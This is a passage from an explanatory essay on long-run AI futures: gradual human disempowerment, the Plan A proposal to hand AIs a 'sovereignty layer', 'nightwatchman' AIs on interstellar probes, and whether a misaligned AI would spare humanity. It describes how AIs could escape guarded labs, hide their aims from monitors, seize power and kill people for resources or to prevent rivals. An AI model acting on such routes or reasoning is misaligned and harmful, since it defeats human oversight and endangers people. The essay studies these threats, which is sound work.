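Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever. Suppose people and AIs start out directing equal amounts of spending, and the amount people direct grows by 5 per cent a year while the amount AIs direct grows by 50 per cent. After twenty years, people have more than two and a half times as much to spend, but they direct less than a thousandth of the economy and no longer decide whether to build launchers. In the absolute case, AIs outbid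 people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in human extinction.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and traces it to many agents rather than a single event, so there is no moment at which a person could shut the process off. Prevention therefore depends mostly on managing AI's place in society, including making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

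*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination needs defending, because people losing their livelihoods would have a strong motive to interrupt the progress while they still had votes. Kulveit and colleagues reply to a version of this worry by arguing that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, so the means of resistance weaken together. That makes resistance harder, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Much depends on speed, since a change that took fifty years would give voters a dozen elections in which to object.

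The comparison with oil states has limits too. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it was already one when it found the oil. A state that no longer needs its citizens loses one reason to treat them well, but it may have other reasons, such as law, habit and the sympathies of those in office. AIs could also help protect citizens if they had good aims of their own and told people plainly where events were heading. Kulveit and colleagues are right that obedient AIs aren't enough, since each could do its narrow job while the whole system drifted. Their argument applies less to AIs that look after the whole system, but such AIs would already be close to governing.

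### Handing over on purpose

Some researchers think people should eventually give AIs some authority, if they do it carefully. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project released in July 2026. It describes what the group thinks governments should do but doesn't predict that they will do it. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have.

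Scott Alexander, an essayist who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the handover in *Introducing Plan A*. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government, the final say over things like nuclear weapons. People keep the policy layer, so an American president or a Chinese leader still makes the day-to-day decisions. But if somebody attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch, the AI in control of the missiles refuses. The handover is meant to remove dangers that come from people, including war and the collapse of the agreements that made a slow approach possible.

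Most of the safeguards come before the handover. The United States and China put nearly all advanced chips in data centres that each can inspect, and in the mid-2030s they stop raising AI abilities at about the level of the best human experts. Millions or billions of these AIs then work on alignment in guarded buildings, with connections to the outside so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything these AIs do and report anything suspicious to human monitors, who can also read the AIs' reasoning. In the scenario, the AIs build a superintelligence in the same year as the handover, but Alexander says that if they ask to wait until 2100, people should let them. The superintelligence then helps governments plan the settlement of space, including who gets which galaxies.

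In the terms used earlier for Tau Ceti, people keep command over ordinary policy while the AIs gain a veto over people. But the AIs would hold the weapons, so people would make policy only because the AIs let them. Alexander says the AIs will let them, because they are fully aligned. If that turned out to be wrong, no human authority could take back the missiles or the launchers. People would have exercised authorship only once, in the years when they shaped the AIs' values. Even that authorship might be divided strangely, since Alexander expects each country to instil its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. He expects the AIs then to settle their conflicts by bargaining that no person could follow.

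Critics doubt that people would still have authority to hand over in 2040. Mitchell Porter, in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, argues that millions of brilliant AIs would escape any political order within a few years, whatever the regulations. A reply defending the scenario gives around a 10 per cent chance that a secret project develops AI better than the top experts by 2040 undetected, and about a 50 per cent chance that the agreement collapses or badly degrades by then. These estimates mostly address a different worry, because Porter is concerned about the legal AIs in the guarded buildings.

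It is also hard to know when the AIs are ready. The scenario has reliable lie detectors for AIs by 2037. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, puts the chance of such hopes coming true in time at about 70 per cent, and adds that a lie detector would miss an AI that sincerely but mistakenly believed itself aligned. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wants a slower handover, and according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the scenario's authors would prefer one too. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But if the agreement has an even chance of failing by 2040, each further year of pause adds to the risk that the race resumes. He and his co-authors put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent, and he sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

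A handover might also come without any agreement between governments. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises draft advice for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. Under this advice, the company would hand over to AIs virtually all the work of developing their successors, along with handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. It should do so only if the AIs are good and competent enough to make each later generation more trustworthy than the last. The drafters admit that the most likely result of following their advice is arguably a takeover by misaligned AIs. They expect real companies to do worse, pressing on until people are too slow to follow what is happening and AIs are in charge without anyone having decided to hand over control.

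The roadmap mentions that people could keep up by uploading some of themselves, so that human minds could work at the speed of AIs and make the difficult judgements. It guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort even with help from powerful AIs, but the company it advises has a year at most.

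## Could anyone on Earth govern probes that are light years away?

No signal can travel faster than light, so a probe's distance sets the shortest possible time between a question and its answer. The delay already matters at the Moon. A message takes about 1.3 seconds to get there, and *From territorial scale to distributed agency* argues that this is enough to make people leave real-time decisions to the AI on board. Farther away, the delays are much longer:

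| Place | One way | There and back | Thinking time for a mind 1,000 times faster than ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes | 4 days to a month |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.25 years | 8.5 years | 8,500 years |
| Tau Ceti | 12 years | 24 years | 24,000 years |
| Centre of the galaxy | 27,000 years | 54,000 years | 54 million years |
| Far edge of the galaxy's disc | 76,000 years | 152,000 years | 152 million years |
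| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 5 billion years |

A fast AI could pause itself to avoid enduring the wait, but the last column matters because it could also keep thinking. While a council on Earth sent a message to Proxima Centauri and waited for the reply, an AI there could do 8,500 years' worth of thinking, which is longer than recorded history.

Empires once ruled by dispatches that could arrive after the facts had changed, as The Space Review points out. But empires have held together with delays of only up to about three months, according to Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites. That is how long a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century, and a message to the nearest star takes 17 times as long.

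People could still change a probe's orders for a while after launch, because a radio message can overtake it. A probe travelling to Tau Ceti at half the speed of light takes 24 years, so new orders will arrive first if people send them within 12 years of launch. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, they have only about 44 days.

Delay weakens command and the veto most. Within the Solar System, people could give orders much as they do now. At Tau Ceti, a council could still order the AI to build a city instead of the telescope, since neither is urgent, but it would wait 24 years to learn whether the AI had obeyed. A veto would require the AI to send its plans to Earth and wait for a reply before acting, so for most of the galaxy the council would have to use its veto before launch. Authorship and bare protection need no messages. Neither does ownership, provided that something at the star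 makes the AI respect the owner's title. Across most of the galaxy, people would therefore have to build their wishes into the probe before launch, which assumes they still had authority then.

### The AI and its own copies

A superintelligence on Earth would have the same trouble with its copies. After a century at Tau Ceti, twelve light years away, a copy that thinks at 1,000 times human speed could have 100,000 years' worth of experience that the original hasn't shared. If the copy's aims changed, the original would find out twelve years later, and its reply would take another twelve years to arrive.

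*Far coordination* suggests that distant parties could coordinate without any contact, because a computation gives the same result wherever and whenever someone runs it. An AI could work out what a distant copy of itself would do by asking what it would do itself. But this works only while the two remain alike and know the same relevant facts, because once they have learned different things, they are no longer running the same computation.

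So the AI would also have to rely on authorship. It would start with an advantage over people, because it could send its whole mind, while people who had not been uploaded could send only a description of what they wanted.

### How an aim might last for a million years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that an institution run by AIs could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be enough for this, without superintelligence. The paper takes AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The institution would have to store its aims without loss, keep acting on them, and prevent anyone from overthrowing it.

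Storage is the easiest part. A computer can keep several copies of each piece of data and go by the majority whenever they disagree. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of corruption between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. With seven, it is wrong about 35 times in a trillion. Engineers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step on several machines. A calculation with a trillion steps needs only about twice as many machines for each step as one with a million. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the copies also have to be in different places.

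Error correction matters especially for machines that reproduce. Living things evolve partly because mistakes in copying their genes create variation for natural selection to act on. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction could remove this source of variation from computer viruses, and it could do the same for probes.

Even a perfectly preserved rule can be unclear. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds, which could be uploads of an institution's founders or AIs that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant. When a dispute arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the situation and follow its ruling. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to calling up the ghosts of James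 Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means.

An institution that already dominated its territory could also protect itself from disruption. It would have to stop other people and AIs from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an equal rival or escaping to unclaimed parts of space. Loyal AIs that greatly outnumbered everyone else could watch them all. Aliens are the main exception, because they might be stronger than the institution when the two first met.

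Nothing in this argument requires the aims to be good. A misaligned AI could use the same methods to preserve its own.

### Can a mind learn without changing what it wants?

If an AI kept its aims in a separate file, it could learn about the world without changing them, and error correction would prevent most accidental changes. But human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can change them. An AI that learned its values might be similar. Its aims would also depend on its concepts, which might change too. For example, an AI told to protect people would eventually have to decide whether uploaded minds are people.

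Finnveden and colleagues accept that values may not be separable, but argue that an institution could keep its original aims even if those of its individual AIs drifted. It could often reset AIs to a state it had already tested. AIs in jobs that need long experience would have supervisors with less exposure to whatever might have changed those AIs. For important decisions, the institution would activate several copies of the original mind and tell them the facts in different orders. If the order changed their verdict, it would know that something was wrong. It could also keep its AIs away from any argument that reliably changed their aims, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technology altogether.

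They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, but admit they can't identify and exclude every possible source. They also warn that repeatedly resetting and testing AIs could be a moral catastrophe if the AIs had feelings.

This reply works best for an institution in one place. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution with complex aims would want one central source to interpret those aims, as far as the speed of light allowed. Across a galaxy, each star would need its own judges. A judge at one star might decide that uploads are people while a judge at another decided that they aren't, even though neither had drifted from the original aims. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that colonies carry rules, fixed in advance, for settling such differences when they meet. By then, one colony might already have built a home for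 a billion uploads, and the other might have refused to run any.

The judges might not be very independent either. The AI that builds a colony, the stored mind that judges it and the programs that supervise it would all arrive in one small package from the same makers, so one flaw could affect them all.

An AI could avoid many new questions by finishing its technology before it left and doing the same thing at every star. That would suit an AI that only wanted to build telescopes, but it would be much harder for one that looked after people, because human societies keep raising questions that nobody foresaw. The aims people would most like to preserve may therefore be among the hardest to preserve.

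### Could anyone correct a colony by force?

If a colony drifted and ignored the messages sent to it, somebody might try to conquer it. That would be difficult if space is defence dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, argues this by imagining a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each run by a civilisation that can use all of its galaxy's energy. He is an AI researcher and warns that he isn't a physicist.

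The first of the attacker's three main weapons is a laser powered by Dyson swarms, whose beam would arrive without warning and could destroy a planet almost at once. But the attacker would be aiming with information five million years out of date by the time the beam arrived. It could predict where stars would be, but not the location of anything that had moved at random.

The attacker could instead fire solid projectiles at close to the speed of light. These can steer towards a moving target, but they travel slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. A small push sideways is enough to make them miss, so the defender doesn't have to destroy them. Invasion ships, the third weapon, have to brake, which makes them visible for thousands of years. They would then face a defender with all its industry close by.

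*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, raises nine objections but concludes that Millidge is probably right. One objection is that deflecting a projectile takes far more than a nudge. In its example, deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules. But accelerating the same projectile to 90 per cent of the speed of light would take about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

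Another objection is that laser beams spread out. Millidge writes of arrays thousands of kilometres across, but the standard formula gives a far larger figure for a target in another galaxy. This makes long-distance attacks harder, which helps his conclusion, but it makes much less difference between neighbouring stars. The other advantages of distance shrink as well:

| | Andromeda attacks the Milky Way | Tau Ceti attacks the Solar System |
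|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when a laser beam arrives | 5 million years | 24 years |
| Distance a target strays in that time after changing its speed by 1 metre per second | 160 billion km | 760,000 km |
| Width of the array that keeps an infrared laser within 300 km of its aim | 100 million km | 500 km |
| Most warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | 280,000 years | 16 months |

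Millidge says that attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, with only a small advantage for the defender. This seriously limits the argument, because an AI would settle the Milky Way one neighbouring star at a time. His conclusion is much better supported at the scale of whole galaxies.

It also applies only to a defender who prepares. Millidge's ideal defender removes the hydrogen from its stars and spreads it among billions of habitats on unpredictable paths. An AI might live like that, but people who stayed on Earth would be on one of the easiest targets in the galaxy. According to the critique, Millidge also assumes that the two sides are equal. A rule about equals would do little to protect people who owned one planet if a superintelligence held everything around them.

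Attackers could also use espionage, hacking or persuasion against a colony without crossing space. Millidge mostly sets these aside, though he expects hacking to favour the defender in the long run because codes are much easier to make than to break. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure, and name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. Sending a harmful message takes almost no resources compared with sending a fleet, and if every colony ran the same software, one message might work on all of them.

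If defence does dominate, the first settlement will be hard to reverse. Wiblin concludes in *War in space* that whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a few million years of settlement could decide who holds what for billions of years. Owners might still trade or give away stars, as Forethought notes, but who ended up with them would depend heavily on who had them at the start.

A reader of Forethought's essay objects that rival institutions might keep fighting, so that natural selection would determine which values survive. The objection is strong while unclaimed stars remain, because the colonies that spread fastest would claim the most stars. It is weaker once every star has an owner that nobody can remove, because no colony could then expand.

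### A nightwatchman on every probe

Defence dominance would protect a colony from its neighbours even if the colony were cruel or reckless. To address this, Forethought proposed on 26 August 2026 requiring every probe that leaves the Solar System to carry a superintelligence that enforces a few rules. It calls this AI a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property. Colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked.

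The nightwatchman would remain stronger than anyone else in its star system. It would stop any further probes from leaving without a copy of itself, and it would enforce property rights and any rules against wasteful races for territory. It could also enforce contracts if both sides agreed. Otherwise, someone in Andromeda could break a promise to someone on Earth and go unpunished for more than two million years. Forethought is less sure that the nightwatchman should also collect taxes.

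The nightwatchman's most important job would be to stop one star system from destroying all the others. The best-known way this could happen is vacuum decay. *Vacuum Decay*, a report on a survey of experts, explains that empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If one small region fell into a lower state, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. According to *Destroying the universe*, there is a 70 per cent chance that such a fall is physically possible, but probably nobody could trigger one on purpose. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that somebody could, given the most advanced technology possible.

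Forethought also proposes that the nightwatchman prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. A colony might cause far more suffering than factory farming does on Earth, and if defenders had a decisive advantage over attackers, nobody outside could stop it.

Governing so many stars would require extraordinary reliability. Suppose each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars had a one in a billion chance of ever causing a disaster that reached all the rest. The expected number of such disasters would be 250. To reduce that number to 0.01, each star's chance would have to be below one in 25 trillion, and that covers only one galaxy. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future to be far below one. It admits that nobody can achieve this today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will make it possible. Verification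 only shows that a program follows its specification, so it wouldn't catch dangers that the specification's writers overlooked.

If all nightwatchmen had the same design, one flaw could turn the most powerful AI at every star into a danger, even with excellent backups. Forethought suggests using several designs, but adds that this makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. If each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, using only one means a 1 per cent chance that every star loses its protection. With ten designs, each used at a tenth of the stars, there is almost no chance that all of them fail, but nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one does.

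Whether the probes should share one design or use several depends on the danger. A single failure is enough to cause vacuum decay, so one very well tested design would be safer. If the danger is suffering, several designs would be safer, because it is better to lose a tenth of the stars than to risk losing them all. Putting several designs on the same probe, each able to block a dangerous act, might help with both dangers, though a faulty design could still misuse that power.

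The rules themselves might be bad. Forethought calls its proposal a lock-in event and says people should settle the final code only after careful reflection. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress forever, but if they are too narrow or too easy to change, somebody will get round or rewrite them. The nightwatchmen would therefore accept updates from "legitimate authorities", such as a vote in which everyone took part.

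If that authority were on Earth, people there would regain some control, though with long delays. They could pass a law against cities at Tau Ceti, and the nightwatchman there would begin to enforce it twelve years later. But collecting votes from the far edge of the galaxy and sending back the result would take 152,000 years, and cosmic expansion would eventually put the most distant settlements out of reach. Forethought doesn't expect many urgent warnings about new ways to destroy the universe, because it thinks scientists will probably have found them before settlement begins. The updates would also create a new danger, since anyone who captured the authority on Earth, or learned to forge its messages, could command the strongest AI at every star. An AI that had seized power could use the same system to control its own copies.

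Forethought also suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. That would limit how long a bad rule could last, and most of the people who ever live might be born after the shutdown. But nobody would then be left to prevent mass suffering within a galaxy.

Surveillance is harder to limit than the short list of rules suggests. The nightwatchman would have to detect superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and plots against itself, which might mean watching every large factory. It would also have to control which AIs people built. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an earlier proposal for Earth, calls rival superintelligences the biggest threat to the watchman's ability to keep the peace. Colonists could choose their own laws, but they couldn't build an AI able to challenge the nightwatchman.

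Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. People would need those guarantees before the first capable probe left, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up, or might find a colony too strong to overpower. One reader who replied to Forethought would rather expand in stages, each time giving everyone ten times more resources and seeing what went wrong before going further. The first seven or so stages could take place within the Solar System, where a correction would arrive within hours. People would find many ordinary faults this way, but they couldn't learn how a nightwatchman would behave after 100,000 years alone.

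## Would an AI that does not care about people leave them alone?

The hopeful answer is that Earth is such a tiny part of space that a superintelligence could take almost everything else without touching it. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, describes this as a common claim among "e/accs", who want AI development to go faster. They are right that a spacefaring AI would give up very little by leaving people alone, but it is disputed whether an AI that gave no weight to people would give up even that.

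### What sparing Earth would cost

Suppose the AI has built a Dyson swarm but leaves a gap so that sunlight still reaches Earth. By the time the Sun's light has travelled that far, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 149.6 million kilometres. Earth blocks a disc with a radius of about 6,370 kilometres. Its share of the light is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

π × 6,370² ÷ (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

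That is about one part in 2.2 billion. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same fraction but writes it as 0.0000045 per cent, which is a hundred times too high.

Keeping only the people would take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. Growing the food takes much more energy than the food contains, but the total would still be tiny. This assumes that the population stays at 8 billion, because the energy needed by a population that keeps growing has no upper limit.

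Leaving a gap in the swarm for Earth would be awkward. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so the gap would not naturally stay in line with Earth. The swarm's infrared glow would also cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Because the Sun is much wider than Earth, a simple hole would also waste light. At Mercury's distance, the hole would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across for people on Earth to see the whole Sun, and one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light would escape through it. Nearly all of that light would miss Earth, though a second layer of collectors could catch what missed.

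The AI may lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean that more than ten trillion possible lives never happened. An indifferent AI wouldn't count lives, but while it delayed, stars would burn unused and some would soon be out of reach. Ord calculates that about three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable, out of some 20 billion. A year's delay therefore loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, and a million years' delay loses about 0.02 per cent.

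Neither of them thinks this is a reason to hurry. Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of never settling space by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would rather be careful than quick. Delay would matter much more to an impatient AI. At the yearly discount of 1 per cent used earlier, waiting a month would reduce the value of everything it hoped to get by one part in 1,200.

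The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano adds up these losses in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* He guesses that an AI could gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources by killing people. Most of that gain would come from avoiding the delay of keeping Earth liveable, which he thinks would be closer to a month than a year. On Ord's figures, a month's delay would reduce the AI's resources by one part in 60 billion, which falls within Christiano's range.

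### A low price is not a reason to pay

Bernard Arnault, who made his fortune in luxury goods, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote his essay. One part in 2.2 billion of that is $77. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, your chance of getting a gift would be small, because he could make only about 2 billion gifts and there are far more than 2 billion things he could spend $77 on.

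Soares and Yudkowsky make the same point using stones as an example. Keeping forty-one stones in your house would take almost no effort, but you probably don't do it. An AI would use 800 gigawatts for people only if it preferred that to any other use of the power.

This reply refutes the argument it addresses. As in the toy galaxy of twelve bits, having plenty of other resources means the AI gives up less by sparing people, but it doesn't give the AI any reason to spare them.

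Christiano objects that leaving people alone would take so few resources that even a faint preference about people, for or against, would matter more to an AI than those resources. He therefore thinks the argument should be about whether an AI would have such a preference. Soares answers that his essay covers only a completely indifferent AI. Such an AI would still have to decide whether people were in its way or useful to it.

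### How industry on Earth could kill people first

An AI that began on Earth would probably build its first factories there. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest it might boil the oceans to cool its computers. Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible and more important cause of death than the Dyson swarm.

Nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses simple models to show that if energy use on a planet like Earth grew by about 1 per cent a year, the planet would probably become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. This would happen whether the energy came from starlight, nuclear power or fossil fuels.

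Industry run by AIs might grow much faster than that. Ord puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs roughly 10,000 times as much from the Sun. If waste heat reached a tenth of the absorbed sunlight, Earth would warm by about 7°C before it radiated the extra energy away. If waste heat equalled the absorbed sunlight, Earth would warm by about 55°C, enough to kill nearly everyone. These rough figures leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air.

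| Growth in energy use | Time until 7°C of warming | Time until 55°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 690 years | 930 years |
| 10% a year | 72 years | 97 years |
| Doubling every year | 10 years | 13 years |
| Doubling every month | 10 months | 13 months |

At the fastest rate, people would die decades before the AI could finish dismantling Mercury on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule. The AI could prevent these deaths by moving its industry into space early, which Christiano guesses would delay it by a month.

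Soares adds that living things are fuel. He recalls, from a calculation he hasn't checked in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if that were true of the whole planet, all life on Earth would hold only as much energy as the Sun gives off in 0.0004 seconds. That energy could speed up an AI that had not yet left Earth, but it would make no difference to one with even a small swarm. Soares is right, though, that an indifferent AI needn't choose between the Sun and the biosphere. It would burn the biosphere too if doing so yielded more energy than it used.

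Competition makes speed much more valuable. Suppose two AIs are fighting for control of the Solar System and the industry of each doubles every month. An AI that delays by a week loses only about one part in 260 billion of the reachable universe, but its rival will have 17 per cent more machinery, and that could decide who gets everything. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of an AI that doesn't care about people and kills them for resources. He thinks a takeover has roughly an even chance of killing billions. Redwood Research also expects a takeover to kill a large share of humanity but thinks literal extinction unlikely.

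### People who could build a rival

People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first even if the people themselves do not. Soares argues that killing people would be easier than protecting everything the AI owns from whatever they build next. It would also be easier than watching people who were trying to hide.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replies in the comments that policing people would take few resources. The AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person without using much more energy than the people themselves. If each person had ten guards, and each guard used as much power as a human body, the guards would together need 8 trillion watts, or one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output.

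But the power the guards use may matter less to the AI than the remaining risk from the people they guard. On Ord's figures, a one in 5 billion chance of losing everything is as bad for the AI as a year's delay. If people under guard still had a one in a billion chance of building a rival that took everything, that risk would be as bad for the AI as a five-year delay. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the risk to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

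Shulman and Christiano have the stronger argument once an AI is securely in charge. Training a powerful AI takes large amounts of advanced hardware, which can be confiscated and is much easier to find than a secret plan. A weaker AI in the middle of a takeover couldn't guard everyone and might face people who still had data centres and weapons. Christiano accepts that such an AI might kill many people because it had no other sure way to stop them. The danger to people would therefore be greatest before the AI was strong enough to control them easily.

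### Would an AI need human workers?

At first, an AI would need people to keep it running. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself. Its chips would need electricity from power stations that people run. The chips last about five to seven years, and only a few companies, scattered around the world, can carry out each step in making new ones. Much of what their engineers know is not written down. New engineers learn it by working alongside experienced ones, so even robots with perfect hands would not automatically have the skills.

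The AI could practise making chips or running a power grid before it acted, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice this much more easily than they would notice that it was lying about its aims. The AI might instead persuade or force engineers to work for it, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries. The argument assumes that the AI cares about the long term. An AI that didn't might not mind dooming itself, though it would also have less reason to seize the world.

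This gives an AI a reason to wait, but not to spare people afterwards. One reader objects that AI Impacts does not try to solve these problems as an AI would, and that the real question is how long an AI would need people. Practising the work may also attract less attention than AI Impacts suggests. Under the competitive pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, companies would pay AIs to run their factories, so the AIs could learn openly. Chips that last five years would also give an AI some time to finish learning without human help. Even if an AI still needed chip engineers and electricians, it would not need the several billion other people.

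Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that people would be much use after that. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also from the book's supplement, they point out that a person working with a chess program now plays worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use an AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. They also doubt that an AI would value human opinions for their variety, as some people hope, because it could design minds that differed from one another far more than people do and used less energy.

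### Could people live by trading with it?

Comparative advantage offers a hope that doesn't depend on people being better than an AI at anything. According to this principle, which economists usually credit to David Ricardo, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The cost of doing a job is whatever else you could have done with the time, and that cost may be lower for the less capable party. Imagine one robot and one person, who can each spend a day making parts or inspecting them:

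| | Parts made in a day | Inspections done in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 10 |

The AI that owns the robot needs ten inspections a day. Without the person's help, the robot spends a tenth of its day inspecting and makes 90 parts. The person makes one part working alone. If the person does the inspections instead, the robot can make 100 parts. The AI could then give the person four parts and keep 96. Each would have more than before, even though the robot is better at both jobs.

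The example assumes that there is only one robot and that keeping the person alive costs nothing. Suppose instead that the person needs 50 units of energy a day for food, warmth and somewhere to live, and that the AI can run as many robots as it has energy for. It no longer has to take a robot away from making parts. It can run another one for a tenth of a day, so it won't pay the person more than that would cost:

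Highest wage = (person's inspections ÷ robot's inspections) × energy to run a robot for a day

| Energy to run a robot for a day | Highest wage | Left after the person's needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 100 units | 50 units |
| 500 units | 50 units | Nothing |
| 50 units | 5 units | 45 units short |

The person has a comparative advantage in inspection in every row, but in the last row it doesn't earn them enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* also points out that having something useful to do doesn't guarantee a living wage. Needing supervision reduces the value of a person's work further. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler's help might be worth less than nothing, because somebody would have to watch the toddler and might have to throw the dinner away.

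Horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how they survived centuries of new technology. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as by road, yet the demand for horses didn't collapse, because cheaper transport led people to send more goods. Railways ruined the long-distance coaches, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses were still needed to carry passengers and goods to and from the stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

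Tractors and motor vehicles eventually did almost everything that horses did. According to the US Department of Agriculture report *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still used these animals for work did so on fewer than ten days a year. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but this didn't stop the decline, because horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

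Tractors replaced horses slowly. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, examine the long period when farms used both. As late as 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 per cent had a tractor and no horses or mules. A farmer then could easily have believed that there would always be work for horses.

Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that people are unlikely to end up like horses, which engines could replace almost completely. He thinks AIs will be less perfect substitutes for people, and that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive. He adds that people own the AIs and will spend part of the profits on things other people make. A reader of his earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, objects that even guaranteed work may not pay enough to buy food.

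Whether better tools would protect people depends on how fast the tools improved. The discussion of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* includes a simple model in which people and robots compete for equipment:

Output = Aₕ × L^α × Kₕ^(1−α) + Aᵣ × Kᵣ

Here L is human labour, Kₕ is the equipment that people use, and Kᵣ is the equipment that runs without them. Aₕ and Aᵣ measure how productive each arrangement is. Economists usually set 1 − α, the share of output from human-run work that goes to the equipment's owners, at about a third. The owners move equipment to wherever it earns the most, so as robots improve, people have less to work with. In this model, wages fall unless Aₕ grows at least a third as fast as Aᵣ. If Aᵣ grows by 10 per cent a year and Aₕ by 2 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and lose nearly two-thirds of their value over 50 years.

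Tabarrok's points have some force in an economy that people still control, but much less if an indifferent AI has taken over, because people would no longer own the AIs or decide how to spend the profits. Such an AI might not trade at all. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that Ricardo's argument requires both sides to be free to refuse a deal and keep living on what they have. Horses never had that choice. Yudkowsky says the labour of the people living in the Americas wasn't necessarily worth more to the European conquerors than the land. An AI that could take Earth's sunlight would compare what people could make with that sunlight to what its own machines could make.

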